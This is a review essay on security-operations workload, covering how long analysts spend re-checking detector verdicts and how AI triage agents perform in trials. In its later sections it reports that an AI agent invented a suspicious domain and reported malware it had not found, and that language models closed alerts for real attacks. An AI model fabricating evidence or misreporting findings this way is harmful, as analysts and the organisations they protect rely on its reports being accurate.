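An analyst working by hand needs about 15 minutes to triage one flagged file with VirusTotal and about an hour to investigate a network alert, according to a trial with US Navy analysts in *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges et al.). These times cover the whole task, including the ticket. Nobody seems to have measured how much of that time goes into testing the detector's verdict and how much into work the analyst would have to do even if the verdict were certain to be right.

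### Work, waiting and delay

Suppose an alert arrives at 9:00 and an analyst opens it at 9:40. The analyst takes two minutes to submit the file to a sandbox, handles another alert while the sandbox runs for five minutes, and then reads the report for three minutes. At 9:50 the analyst isolates the computer. The check took five minutes of work and five minutes of waiting, but the attacker had 50 minutes, mostly because the alert sat in a queue.

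The wait for a sandbox can be longer than the run itself. The commercial sandboxes that Küchler and colleagues tested ran a program for four minutes at most. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020) tested four commercial malware detectors, one of which runs files in a sandbox before scoring them. That product took an average of 1,039 seconds, or just over 17 minutes, to raise an alert after a file arrived. A product that examines network files without running them took 15 seconds. In a second test, with updated products and more realistic traffic, the median times were 258 seconds and less than one second. Unpacking compressed files slowed both products considerably, so the wait probably depends a lot on what else is in the sandbox's queue.

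The best figures on the delay before containment come from the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), which covers how quickly organisations typically respond to confirmed threats, counting from initial detection to scoping or containment. Only 3% answered "within seconds", down from 8% a year earlier. Another 40% said minutes, 38% hours, and 13% a day or several days. Lemon thinks the slowdown probably reflects more complex incidents, which teams have to validate and scope carefully before they act, but has no data on the cause.

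Some SOCs set themselves deadlines. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) reports an interview with a manager whose team had 30 minutes to mitigate the most urgent attacks and 48 hours for the least urgent, and met these targets 87% of the time. Intruders took 48 minutes on average in 2024 to move on from the first computer they had broken into, according to a figure from the security company CrowdStrike cited in *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026). A 15-minute lookup fits into those 48 minutes only if somebody opens the alert soon after it arrives.

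### The Navy trial of orchestration software

Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software connects a SOC's tools and carries out routine steps from a playbook. It can send a file to VirusTotal, search the SIEM and fill in a ticket while the analyst stays in one window. Bridges and colleagues tested six commercial SOAR products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for a US Navy competition.

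The 24 participants spent more than 200 hours on investigations. Of these, 21 came from four US Navy SOCs and three from the laboratory itself, and their experience ranged from five months to 21 years. They worked through the written procedures on the researchers' simulated network. A script noted every second which window was active, so the researchers could work out how long each investigation took and how often the analyst switched windows. There were four main tasks:

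| Task | What the analyst did | Time without orchestration software |
|---|---|---|
| Malware triage | Retrieved a quarantined file, got its VirusTotal rating, classified it and recorded the result | About 15 minutes |
| Malware investigation | Sent a suspicious file to a sandbox and reported a final decision | Not published |
| Network alert | Decided whether the alert was real and searched the SIEM for affected machines | About an hour |
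| Report on an address | Read recorded traffic for one internal address and wrote a formatted report | At least an hour |

With orchestration software, malware triage became "almost instantaneous", because a playbook could carry out the whole chain. Across all the tasks, four of the six products clearly reduced both the average investigation time and the number of window switches. With the other two, analysts did about as well as with no product. The researchers converted each measurement to a scale from 0 to 1 before publishing it, so we can't tell how many minutes or switches the four products saved. They found that analysts with a product finished faster even when they switched windows as often as analysts without one, so less switching cannot explain all of the time saved.

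However, tickets written by hand scored better on average than those from any of the six products when the researchers graded them for accuracy and completeness against a model answer. The researchers blame the automatic form-filling, since the same product might fill in a field in one investigation and leave it blank in the next. They also suspect that analysts trusted the forms too much. One participant wanted a "double check option" and said analysts need to review tickets before closing them.

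A ticket can lose points for an empty field even when the decision about the file is right. But if the empty field is the VirusTotal rating, the next analyst may have to repeat the lookup, which would use up some of the time saved on the first investigation.

Automated checks also depend on outside services. When the researchers cut the internet connection and started a malware investigation, one of the six products completed its ticket and warned that some queries had failed. Another finished its playbook with an incorrect result. Three got stuck partway, and the last, which ran in the cloud, could not start.

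The comparison with manual work is weaker than the 200 hours suggest, because analysts did only six of the 68 tests without a product. Most participants tried two or three products, so practice alone may have made them faster in later tests. The vendors had just 13 working days to prepare, and several analysts thought the products would improve with more tuning. Analysts received one file at a time and were told to look it up. The trial therefore shows how long a prescribed lookup takes, but not how often a busy analyst would choose to do one.

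### Surveys of false alarms

The Navy analysts tended to give slightly better ratings to the products they performed worse with, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people whether something wastes their time.

In Lemon's survey, sponsored by the security vendor Rapid7, 73% of respondents chose false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% in 2024. They could choose any number of answers from a list, and the published counts imply a sample of about 300 people. When asked how frequently they encounter false positives, 62% chose one of the two highest answers, "41%–80%" or ">80%", though it is unclear what these are percentages of. If respondents took them to mean the share of alerts that are false, most of them work with detectors that are wrong about half the time or more, but they could still be clearing each false alarm in seconds.

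Many SOCs may not know how long their analysts take to re-check a verdict. A SOC that counts only incidents cannot tell whether an extra lookup takes one minute or ten. In the SANS Institute's 2026 SOC survey, the number of incidents handled was the most commonly reported performance measure, at 70%. About 150 of the 444 respondents completed the survey's metrics section.

Vendors' surveys come closer to measuring time, but the vendors have a commercial interest in the results. Splunk, which sells a SIEM, surveyed 2,058 security leaders, including managers, analysts and engineers, for *State of Security 2025* (2025). 55% said they deal with too many false positives, and 57% said they lose investigation time because of gaps in how they manage data. An older study by the vendor Exabeam and the Ponemon Institute found that analysts in American companies spend about a quarter of their time on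 erroneous alerts, according to BetaNews' *25 percent of security analysts' time is wasted on false positives*. Prophet Security, which sells software that shortens investigations, reports an average of roughly 75 minutes per investigation in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026).

These numbers can't all apply to the same kind of alert. The Exabeam study also found that security teams must handle nearly 4,000 alerts a week. At 75 minutes each, that would take about 5,000 hours, a full week's work for 125 analysts, which is far more than a typical SOC has. So most alerts must get a quick look or none at all, and the 75 minutes presumably apply to the few that analysts investigate properly.

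Older research does not establish how much time re-checking takes either. *Ask Me Anything* (2017) puts alert triage at 50% of an analyst's time, and *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) assumes that analysts spend 80% of a shift on alert analysis. Both figures include time spent on real attacks as well as false alarms.

Kokulu and colleagues found much less concern about false positives. Of the eight SOC analysts and ten managers they interviewed, only one analyst and two managers considered false positives a major issue. Far more of them, 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers, complained that the SOC did not know which devices were on its network.

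The interviewees did have false positives, and all of them said they tune their detectors by hand, correcting false alerts one by one as they come up. One manager offered to eliminate every false positive but warned that the SOC would then miss some real attacks. So a SOC can have many false alarms and still regard them as a routine chore. That would reconcile these interviews with Lemon's survey, since respondents who could tick any number of challenges probably included some chores.

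The samples also differ in ways that could matter. Kokulu and colleagues recruited mostly through their own contacts and did their interviews at least six years before Lemon's survey. Neither study timed anybody. One analyst in the interviews complained that it took a long time to work out how the data in a report related to the organisation's own infrastructure, but analysts have to do this for real attacks too.

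### What cost models assume

Calculating the cost of a detector requires an estimate of the analyst's time. In *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, Iannacone and Bridges (2019) report that, according to SOC operators, a Tier 1 analyst spends about 10 minutes on an alert that has a ticket, and a Tier 2 analyst up to two hours. Iannacone and Bridges assume that Tier 1 resolves half of the alerts and that an hour of work costs $70. An average alert then costs about $80, of which $12 is for Tier 1.

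The later model in *Beyond the Hype* uses the same wage but assumes an hour to triage any alert, which a SOC lead considered reasonable. A false alarm therefore costs about $70. A real detection costs another $280 for four hours of incident response, plus any damage from the attack.

The machine-learning detector for individual computers that Bridges and colleagues tested wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless files. Under the assumptions above, a network with 1,000 addresses and 125,000 new files a year would have about 3,650 false alarms a year, which would take about 3,650 hours to triage and cost about $256,000. The true figures may be much lower, because the researchers deliberately included harmless programs that another detection tool often misjudged.

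Casoria and colleagues assume that an analyst spends 10 minutes on a low-severity alert, 30 on a medium one and 60 on a high one. They based these figures on their own experience and had senior practitioners review them, because no standard method exists for measuring analysts' effort. They note that most industry figures record elapsed time rather than time worked, and do not break it down by task. They assign 20% of the effort to triage, 50% to analysis and 30% to documentation. With 1,000 alerts a day, of which 208 reach a person, this comes to about 69 hours of work a day, including almost 21 hours of documentation.

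Those 69 hours include no time spent on false alarms, because Casoria and colleagues assume that software removes them before a person sees the queue, partly through automatic reputation lookups. In *Beyond the Hype*, every false alarm takes an analyst an hour. Two reasonable models can therefore give very different estimates of the time analysts spend on false alarms, depending on whether software or a person is assumed to do the first check.

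*SherAgent* (2026) presents a system for investigating attacks automatically. In its user study, people needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate a high-severity alert.

| Source | What the figure covers | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iannacone and Bridges | Tier 1 work on an alert with a ticket | 10 | Conversations with SOC operators |
| *SherAgent* | Triage and investigation of a high-severity alert | 10–20 | User study |
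| Bridges and colleagues, Navy trial | Triage of one file with VirusTotal | 15 | Timed trial |
| Casoria and colleagues | All work on a low-, medium- or high-severity alert | 10, 30 or 60 | Experience, with expert review |
| Bridges and colleagues, *Beyond the Hype* | Triage of any alert | 60 | Estimate that a SOC lead considered reasonable |
| Prophet Security | One investigation | 75 | Vendor's survey |

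Labour may also be the smaller part of the cost. In *Beyond the Hype*, the damage from an attack after t minutes is

damage = $2,000 × 2^(−(15/t)²)

so it is about $4 after five minutes, $1,000 after 15 minutes and $1,915 after an hour. The researchers stop this clock when the detector raises the alert. The hour of triage that follows costs $70 in wages but adds no damage, which makes sense only if something contains the attack at the moment of the alert.

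Suppose instead that the attack continues until the analyst has finished. If the detector caught it immediately, the hour of triage adds $1,915 of damage. Even if only one alert in 20 is real, that averages $96 per alert, more than the analyst's wage for the hour. The shape of the damage curve is an assumption, and slow attacks would do less damage in an hour. But a SOC that counts only analysts' time could easily miss the larger cost.

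### Duplicated and necessary work

The claim that "a quarter of analysts' time goes on false positives" doesn't measure wasted re-checking, because analysts had to check those alerts to find out that they were false. The detector's mistakes made that work necessary, and the check may have prevented a needless shutdown.

One way to separate re-checking from other work is to ask which steps the analyst could skip if the verdict were certainly right. In the invented case of the PDF converter, the analyst would still need to search the logs for other infected machines, find the owner of the old laptop and write the ticket. The analyst could skip the multi-scanner lookup, so it counts as re-checking. The sandbox run was only partly re-checking, because it tested the verdict but also supplied the domain for the log search. Timing each tool separately would not show how much of the sandbox time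 to count as re-checking.

Re-checking duplicates work only when it turns up evidence the detector already used, as when a lookup returns the same verdict from related engines. Analysts usually can't tell in advance whether this will happen, so some duplicated work is unavoidable.

An invented example shows how much depends on this distinction. Suppose a machine-learning detector flags 50 files a day and an analyst spends 15 minutes on each, as in the Navy trial. The remaining assumptions are guesses:

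- The lookup takes five of the 15 minutes, and retrieving the file, acting on it and writing the ticket take the other ten.
- Half of the lookups bring no new evidence.
- The analyst sends ten of the files to a sandbox, with ten minutes of work for each. Half of this time goes into testing the verdict and half into collecting addresses for the log search.
- Every sandbox run brings some new evidence.

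| Work per day | Total minutes | Re-checking | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up 50 files | 250 | 250 | 125 |
| Retrieving files, acting and writing tickets | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Sandbox work on ten files | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 850 | 300 | 125 |

In this example, re-checking takes five hours a day, or 35% of the work, and duplicated checks take about two hours, or 15%. At $59.40 an hour, the rate Casoria and colleagues use for a junior analyst, the duplicated checks cost $124 a day, or about $45,000 a year. Waiting for the sandbox adds nothing to these figures if the analyst can work on other alerts in the meantime.

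The result depends heavily on the guesses. If a lookup takes one minute and only a quarter of lookups are duplicates, the SOC loses less than 13 minutes a day. If a lookup takes ten minutes and three-quarters are duplicates, it loses more than six hours a day, about 30 times as much. Orchestration software could cut the time spent on lookups to almost nothing, but half of them would still produce no new evidence.

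A SOC could replace these guesses with measurements. It could log active windows, as Bridges and colleagues did in the Navy trial, to measure how long each check takes. On a sample of alerts, it could also ask analysts to write down a provisional decision before each check, to measure how often checking changes the decision. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that research on triage tools report the time to investigate. That would make the tools easier to compare, but a single total per alert would still combine necessary and duplicated work.

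## What happens when an AI agent runs the checks?

If analysts spend hours a day copying addresses from one tool into another, a SOC may want software to do it. Orchestration software follows a fixed playbook. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, that can call other programs. It is more flexible because it chooses each lookup based on the result of the last one. It reads the alert, runs the lookups, and writes a report with its own verdict, which the analyst then has to judge along with the original machine-learning verdict.

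The most detailed study of such an agent comes from the university SOC where Banstola and colleagues did their fieldwork. Two doctoral students worked there as Tier 1 analysts, built an agent called the Companion around the routine they had learned, and offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months of the fieldwork. The SOC's alerts came largely from written signatures, so the machine verdict being checked is the Companion's, and the results are only indirect evidence about how analysts treat a malware classifier.

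### The Companion at work

An analyst starts the Companion by giving it a ticket number. The Companion looks up the outside address or domain in VirusTotal and other reputation services, then queries the SIEM for the internal machine involved. It uses address-assignment records and the device register to find the machine's owner. It then drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with a verdict and a recommended action. The Companion can only read data, so it cannot close a ticket or block an address. It runs on a computer inside the SOC, which keeps names and internal addresses off other companies' servers.

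Six analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets between April 29 and July 31, 2026, and three of them handled 100. The managers allowed only experienced analysts to take part, because they would be less likely to miss wrong information. Analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, so the 108 are not a random sample of the SOC's alerts. The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst eventually filed.

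### Screenshots

The first version of the Companion gave its lookup results as text. The results were correct, but analysts would not accept them, and one repeated every query by hand. In more than four weeks, analysts used the Companion on only three tickets.

On May 28 the researchers added screenshots. Whenever the Companion looked something up, a separate program opened the corresponding web page and captured it. The language model could invent a VirusTotal result in text, but it could not produce images, so an analyst could see at a glance from the screenshot that the result was real.

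Use then rose from almost nothing to 47.9% of the SOC's tickets over the last four weeks of measurement. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the 105 tickets that followed the change. The median share of the draft's text that reached the final report also rose, from 50% to 96.7%. Banstola and colleagues do not treat this as a controlled comparison, since only three tickets predate the change. They also revised the report layout in July, which may have contributed to the later growth. Their best evidence that the screenshots helped is that, while working alongside the analysts, they saw attitudes change noticeably once the screenshots appeared.

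Analysts may have wanted the screenshots for the case file as much as for their own reassurance, since they had always attached them to their reports. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, reviewed 13 guidelines on security reports and interviewed 15 practitioners. The requirements they drew from the guidelines included that a report should let a third party review the investigation. A screenshot meets that requirement even if the analyst never doubted the result.

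### What analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts accepted the Companion's evidence more readily than its judgment:

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which analysts kept it (of 108) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content, in whole or in part | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommendation | 74 | 69% |

The 91% is a loose measure because it includes every report that kept some of the draft's text. Analysts used the text essentially unchanged on 35 tickets and partly on 63, and wrote their own report on the other ten. How much text an analyst keeps is also a poor measure of trust, because it depended partly on layout. When analysts rewrote the Companion's instructions, a median of 98.2% of the text survived, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions.

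The verdicts are more informative. The published counts work out as follows:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

When analysts changed a verdict, they nearly always made it less alarming. Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that they changed to benign, 15 concerned the tunnelling service that students at the university often use. The Companion could not look up that local habit. Analysts also deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets, in two cases because somebody had already carried it out. They never added an action.

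Analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts, but their agreement does not establish that the Companion was right every time. They had read its draft before they decided, and nobody independent investigated the tickets again. If both the Companion and the analyst missed an attack, that ticket would be among the 38.

### Seven conflicts and an invented domain

On seven tickets, the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the Companion. Either verdict was reasonable on the other six, and five of those depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a malicious signature. In four of those five, the analysts closed the ticket as benign because the firewall had already dropped the traffic, although a blocked attack is still an attack. Some of the disagreement may therefore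 be about what "benign" means.

The clear error began when a Windows computer contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their public IP address. Password-stealing malware also uses such sites, so the visit triggered a signature, and the alert linked to a VirusTotal page about one such program as background reading. The Companion took the program's hash from that link, looked it up, and reported the malware as if it had been on the computer, even though its own draft noted that the computer's logs contained no matching activity.

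To catch this mistake, the analyst had to notice that nothing connected the file on VirusTotal to this computer. A screenshot would not have exposed the mistake, because the page and the malware on it were both real.

The Companion also invented a piece of evidence. On a ticket about the tunnelling service, it flagged a domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup result as suspicious. The domain name fitted the pattern in the alert, so it looked like a real finding. The analyst discovered the mistake only by asking where the domain had come from.

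Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. This was the only ticket of the 108 on which they recorded an analyst asking the Companion to explain its method or source. On 91 tickets, analysts sent no message after the opening request. They could still inspect the Companion's steps and the raw results on screen, so they may have checked its work without messaging it.

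In an earlier trial at the same SOC, an analyst's follow-up request led the agent to change its verdict. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes an alert about a possible attack on a database through a web server. The signature looked for a database command called REVERSE. The agent called the alert malicious and recommended isolating the server, based on the signature match and VirusTotal detections for the outside address. The analyst then told it to examine the traffic, which contained a web request for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. The agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive. It could have read the traffic log from the start, but its first report relied too heavily on other parties' opinions.

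### Time per ticket

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They measured the time from loading a ticket to closing it, and compared this with what the analysts had said in interviews about working by hand:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median minutes with the Companion | Analyst's own estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 | 10 to 20 minutes |
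| A3 | 39 | 7.6 | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a novel ticket |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

The saving is about half for A3 and could be anywhere from 1% to 50% for A2, depending on which end of the estimate is right. A5's median is within the range for complex tickets but more than twice the estimate for routine ones, so the Companion may have slowed A5 down. The researchers include A5 in their estimate because A5 later said that the Companion saved ten minutes per ticket.

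The measured times include interruptions, which makes the Companion look slower than it was. Other weaknesses could make it look better than it was. Analysts may have remembered manual work as slower than it was, and they may have used the Companion only for tickets that suited it. They also gave their opinions of the Companion to the colleagues who had built it.

The earlier trial timed both methods, but on only eight tickets. The two researchers who handled them had built the agent, and they worked each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent. They reported a time saving of about 40%, but the result depended heavily on the order, because a ticket was quicker to solve the second time. The agent cut the total time by 56% when they worked by hand first, but by only 4% when they used the agent first.

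Comparing only first attempts is fairer. These averaged 15 minutes and 54 seconds by hand and 9 minutes and 59 seconds with the agent, or 37% less time. Each average comes from four tickets, and the two methods were used on different tickets, but the 37% reduction falls within the later estimate.

### What analysts ask a chatbot

Analysts can also use a language model without letting it run any checks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, which runs security monitoring for other organisations and partly funded the research. They had volunteered for the pilot and could use the model for any work task, as long as they did not give it confidential data.

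About 31% of the queries were about commands, often "what does this do?", and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked whether something was malicious or a threat. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and context from a model and prefer to make the decision themselves.

That would fit the university SOC, where analysts kept the Companion's findings more often than its verdicts. But a simpler explanation for the 4% is that analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a verdict. It had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, so it could not look up an address or find out what had happened on a customer's computer. It also often pointed out suspicious behaviour when it explained a command, so an analyst who asked only what a command did could still get something close to a verdict.

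The study did not measure whether the answers were correct or improved decisions. One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while others continued despite apparent errors. Singh and colleagues did not interview the analysts, so their reasons are unknown. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that co-funded the work, plans a follow-up with two years of data and more attention to analysts' experiences.

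### Trials by vendors

Most other trials of AI triage come from companies that sell it. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, tested AI agents in its own SOC. At first, the agents' verdicts were right about 60% of the time. Analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than triaging the case by hand. Elastic then gave the agents more context, including instructions for each detection rule, information about the employee involved, and analysts' reasons for closing similar cases in the previous 30 days. Accuracy rose to 92%, and analysts could close a case with one click.

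Elastic's 92% accuracy figure measures how often the AI's verdict agrees with the reason the analyst gives for closing the case. The analyst can see the AI's verdict first, and a one-click button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct" fills in the closing notes, so an analyst who clicks without checking raises the measured accuracy. The agents also learn from past closing reasons, which they are instructed to treat as the truth, so the AI could learn a mistake that analysts make repeatedly. Even so, the improvement may well be real. Elastic has since let AI close 12% of cases on its own.

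The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tested Dropzone AI's product with 148 analysts. According to Dropzone AI, analysts who used it finished one investigation in 58 minutes instead of 105 and another in 30 instead of 78. They were also more accurate, at 97% against 68% in the first case and 85% against 63% in the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) notes that these were simulated investigations of already escalated alerts. The results are encouraging for long investigations, but SOC analysts spend much less than an hour on most alerts.

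The most informative vendor trial included planted errors in the agent's output. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product that judges emails employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening malware. The 167 professional analysts each classified 25 real emails, outside their normal jobs. One group saw the agent's verdict and reasons, and a control group did not. Each set of emails included one malicious email that the agent wrongly labelled harmless and one harmless email that it wrongly labelled malicious.

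Analysts who saw the agent's false "harmless" verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. The false "malicious" verdict made no clear difference. Correct verdicts helped analysts, who cleared 86% of the harmless emails when the agent had cleared them, compared with 65% otherwise.

Bono argues that analysts should therefore skip the emails that the agent considers harmless, since checking them takes time and catches little. That policy accounts for most of the trial's main result, which was that analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But the control group caught 83% of the same malicious emails, which suggests that analysts could instead judge a small sample of the supposedly harmless emails without seeing the agent's verdict. This would take far less time than checking everything and would show how many attacks the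 agent misses.

Over-reliance on AI is a central concern among the 25 SOC practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Banstola and colleagues are less worried about it because their analysts changed verdicts and caught errors. They acknowledge that the Companion was not an official system and that analysts used it at their own risk, which probably made them careful. Their study also had no planted errors, so it could not measure how many false benign verdicts the analysts would have caught.

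If agents close alerts without a person, their errors matter more than the number of alerts they remove. Stellar Cyber advertises that its product closes 64% of false positives, but that figure alone does not measure how many real attacks it also closes. In an experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had been shown evidence of an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught disappeared from the analysts' queue.

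Other agents do better in tests. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) missed 14 of 475 real threats, but raised a false alarm on 85 of 319 harmless cases. The two tests used different data, so a SOC could not use either one to predict how an agent would perform on the SOC's own alerts.

### Does the work disappear or move?

An agent saves time only if checking its report takes less work than doing the investigation. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to triage an alert by hand and three to read an agent's report. If the analyst rejects 40% of the reports and triages those alerts by hand, the average is seven minutes per alert, a saving of 30%. This assumes the analyst can recognise a bad report in three minutes. If the only way to find the bad ones is to repeat every investigation, the average rises to 13 minutes, which is longer than working without the agent. This would explain why Elastic's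 summaries were useless to its analysts when 60% of the verdicts were right.

With the screenshots, analysts no longer had to repeat a lookup to find out whether its result was real. They still had to decide whether the Companion had looked in the right places and interpreted the results correctly. On 12 tickets, analysts filled in details about the device, user or traffic that the Companion's tools had failed to retrieve. On 51 tickets, nearly half the total, they attached at least one screenshot of their own, which suggests that they still opened some of the tools themselves.

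Duplicated evidence is also no more useful when an agent collects it. If a report lists several related engines that agree, the longer list could even make a wrong verdict more convincing.

Some of the work moves to other people. Elastic's engineers write instructions for each detection rule, and the university's researchers had to connect the Companion to the SOC's tools and keep adjusting it. The time per ticket doesn't include this work, which can also be wasted. In a 2026 survey by the vendor Prophet Security, 46% of teams that had built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them. Still, 72% of all teams using AI for investigations said it had cut the time by at least a quarter.

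*Agentic SOC explained*, by the security software vendor Vectra AI, cites a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners in which 57% of the teams that used AI in their SOC still required a person to review every verdict. The figure does not measure how thorough those reviews are, and a review could be anything from a new log search to one click. To find out what the reviews achieve, a SOC could have a second analyst investigate a sample of closed tickets without seeing the agent's report, then count how often that analyst's decision differs from the original one.

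## How many errors does re-checking catch?

Nobody seems to have counted how many wrong machine-learning verdicts SOC analysts correct in their daily work. The closest measurements come from experiments in which analysts judged alerts from other kinds of detectors, mainly written rules. In the most useful of these, junior analysts dismissed 95% of the alerts that didn't matter but also dismissed a third of the alerts that came from attacks.

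### Two rates and an outside source of truth

Measuring re-checking requires both the share of wrong verdicts that analysts correct and the share of right verdicts that they overturn. One figure alone is easy to manipulate. An analyst who closes every alert without reading it corrects all of the detector's false positives, but also overturns every correct detection. Overall accuracy can hide this. In the earlier example, where 95 of 1,094 flagged files were malicious, this analyst would be right 91% of the time.

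To count the errors that re-checking catches, researchers need to know which alerts were real, independently of the tools the analysts used. Suppose researchers count a file as malicious whenever ten VirusTotal engines flag it. An analyst who simply follows VirusTotal will then look almost perfect, even on files that the engines get wrong. Closed cases are no better, because they record what the analyst concluded.

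A SOC also doesn't know which attacks it has missed. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with software that replays recorded attack traffic into a SOC's sensors at times the analysts don't know, then compares the analysts' reports with the planted attacks. The idea comes from LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, which also has to detect rare events without knowing when one has occurred.

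The researchers tested the method on 124 students, who formed 63 groups and watched a SOC's alerts for 50 minutes. The software planted two attacks, so the researchers knew the right answers in advance. At least one attack was reported by 57% of the groups with a noisy set-up and 71% of those with a quieter one. Only 48 of the 162 reports concerned a planted attack. The students knew that at least one attack was coming and faced no penalty for false reports, so these figures don't show how well professional analysts would do.

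### Planted attacks in a commercial SOC

Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *'Give Me Structure'*, used the same software with ten junior analysts at a commercial SOC. The study used 178 ordinary alerts and 22 from ten replayed attacks, as in the field study described earlier. A senior analyst, without being told the answers, labelled 50 of the 200 alerts, including all 22 from the attacks. Five of the junior analysts worked as usual, and the other five followed a four-step procedure that later became the basis for the four-tab SIEM panel.

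Each group correctly dismissed 53 of the 56 alerts that needed no escalation (95%), but analysts who worked as usual escalated 29 of the 44 attacks (66%), while those with the procedure escalated 39 (89%). If an alert counts as a verdict that something needs attention, analysts working as usual corrected 95% of the wrong verdicts and overturned 34% of the right ones. Individual analysts varied a lot. Among those working as usual, one recognised eight of nine attack alerts and another recognised three of eight.

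Analysts without the procedure typically dismissed an alert after a single step. One dismissed an alert about contact with a botnet's control server because the connection contained ten packets, fewer than 50. The SOC considers that number relevant to password-guessing attacks, which had nothing to do with this alert. Two others dismissed a malware alert partly because alerts of that type had usually been false. An analyst in the procedure group also said such alerts were never interesting, but escalated this one after the group looked at the surrounding alerts and found that it was connected with another suspicious one.

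The comparison has some weaknesses. The first five recruits got the procedure and the next five did not, so the groups may have differed in other ways. All the planted attacks involved malware. The senior analyst used much the same data as the juniors to decide which of the other alerts were harmless, so the labels behind the 95% are less independent than those behind the 66%.

In the later field study at this SOC, Kersten and colleagues counted how often analysts used an outside tool, such as VirusTotal, to look for evidence of an attack. Analysts did so in 35 of 44 investigations of real attacks, but in only 125 of 356 investigations of other alerts. Skipping this step saves time when the logs already show that an attack failed, but it also means that analysts dismissed many alerts without any evidence from outside the organisation.

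### Right decisions with weak explanations

Moosmann and colleagues tested more experienced staff on real alarms from their own SOC. In April 2025, 12 full-time analysts in German-speaking Europe had 30 minutes to judge six cases, all several weeks old. They could use their normal SIEM, their case-management system and a database of the organisation's devices, but no AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words.

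| Case | Type of alarm | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scheduled scan by the organisation's own vulnerability scanner | False | 12 | 8 |
| 2. Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allowed | False | 11 | 1 |
| 3. Computer trying to contact an attacker's control server | True | 9 | 5 |
| 4. Windows checking whether it has an internet connection | False | 9 | 2 |
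| 5. Repeated packets on an unstable WiFi connection | False | 9 | 3 |
| 6. Malicious script that the security software quarantined | True | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72, or 83%. They cleared 41 of the 48 false alarms and recognised 19 of the 24 true alarms. Of the other five true alarms, they wrongly dismissed four and skipped one.

The analysts gave explanations with 57 of their correct decisions, and the researchers accepted only 22 of these explanations, or 39%. (The counts by case add up to 23.) An explanation had to show why the alarm was true or false, or be useful to another analyst, so "this is suspicious" was not enough. The 39% probably understates what the analysts understood, because they had about five minutes per case and, as Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge, some may have known the reason but expressed it badly.

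Some of the correct decisions look lucky, however. In the second case, one analyst closed an alarm because they thought a developer was downloading Ubuntu, a free operating system. This SOC wants analysts to investigate such downloads because they can conceal malicious activity. Closing the alarm was correct, but the same reasoning could lead the analyst to close another one wrongly.

An analyst's confidence did not indicate how good their explanations were. One very confident analyst finished in 18 minutes without looking at details such as addresses and domains, while another with a low opinion of their own SOC skills gave several good explanations. More than ten years in IT did not guarantee a good explanation either. These observations are about individuals in a group of 12 and concern their explanations, not their decisions.

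Three of the best performers compared several log fields and cross-checked the SIEM against the device database. Others complained of missing information that was nearly always available in one of these sources. This suggests that a second source helps if the analyst finds and uses it, although the researchers only noticed the pattern afterwards.

The fourth case shows how hard it is to tell a true alarm from a false one, even with access to the SOC's records. The paper counts it as a false alarm in its results but calls it a true alarm in a footnote, because the machine involved should never have produced this traffic. If the footnote is right, the nine decisions counted as correct were mistakes, and the analysts dismissed 13 of 36 true alarms (36%) rather than four of 24 (17%).

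The SOC's standard detection rules raised all these alarms, so the study measures how well analysts triage with their normal tools. Testing how well they correct a machine-learning model's errors would require a separate study.

### More false alarms and more time

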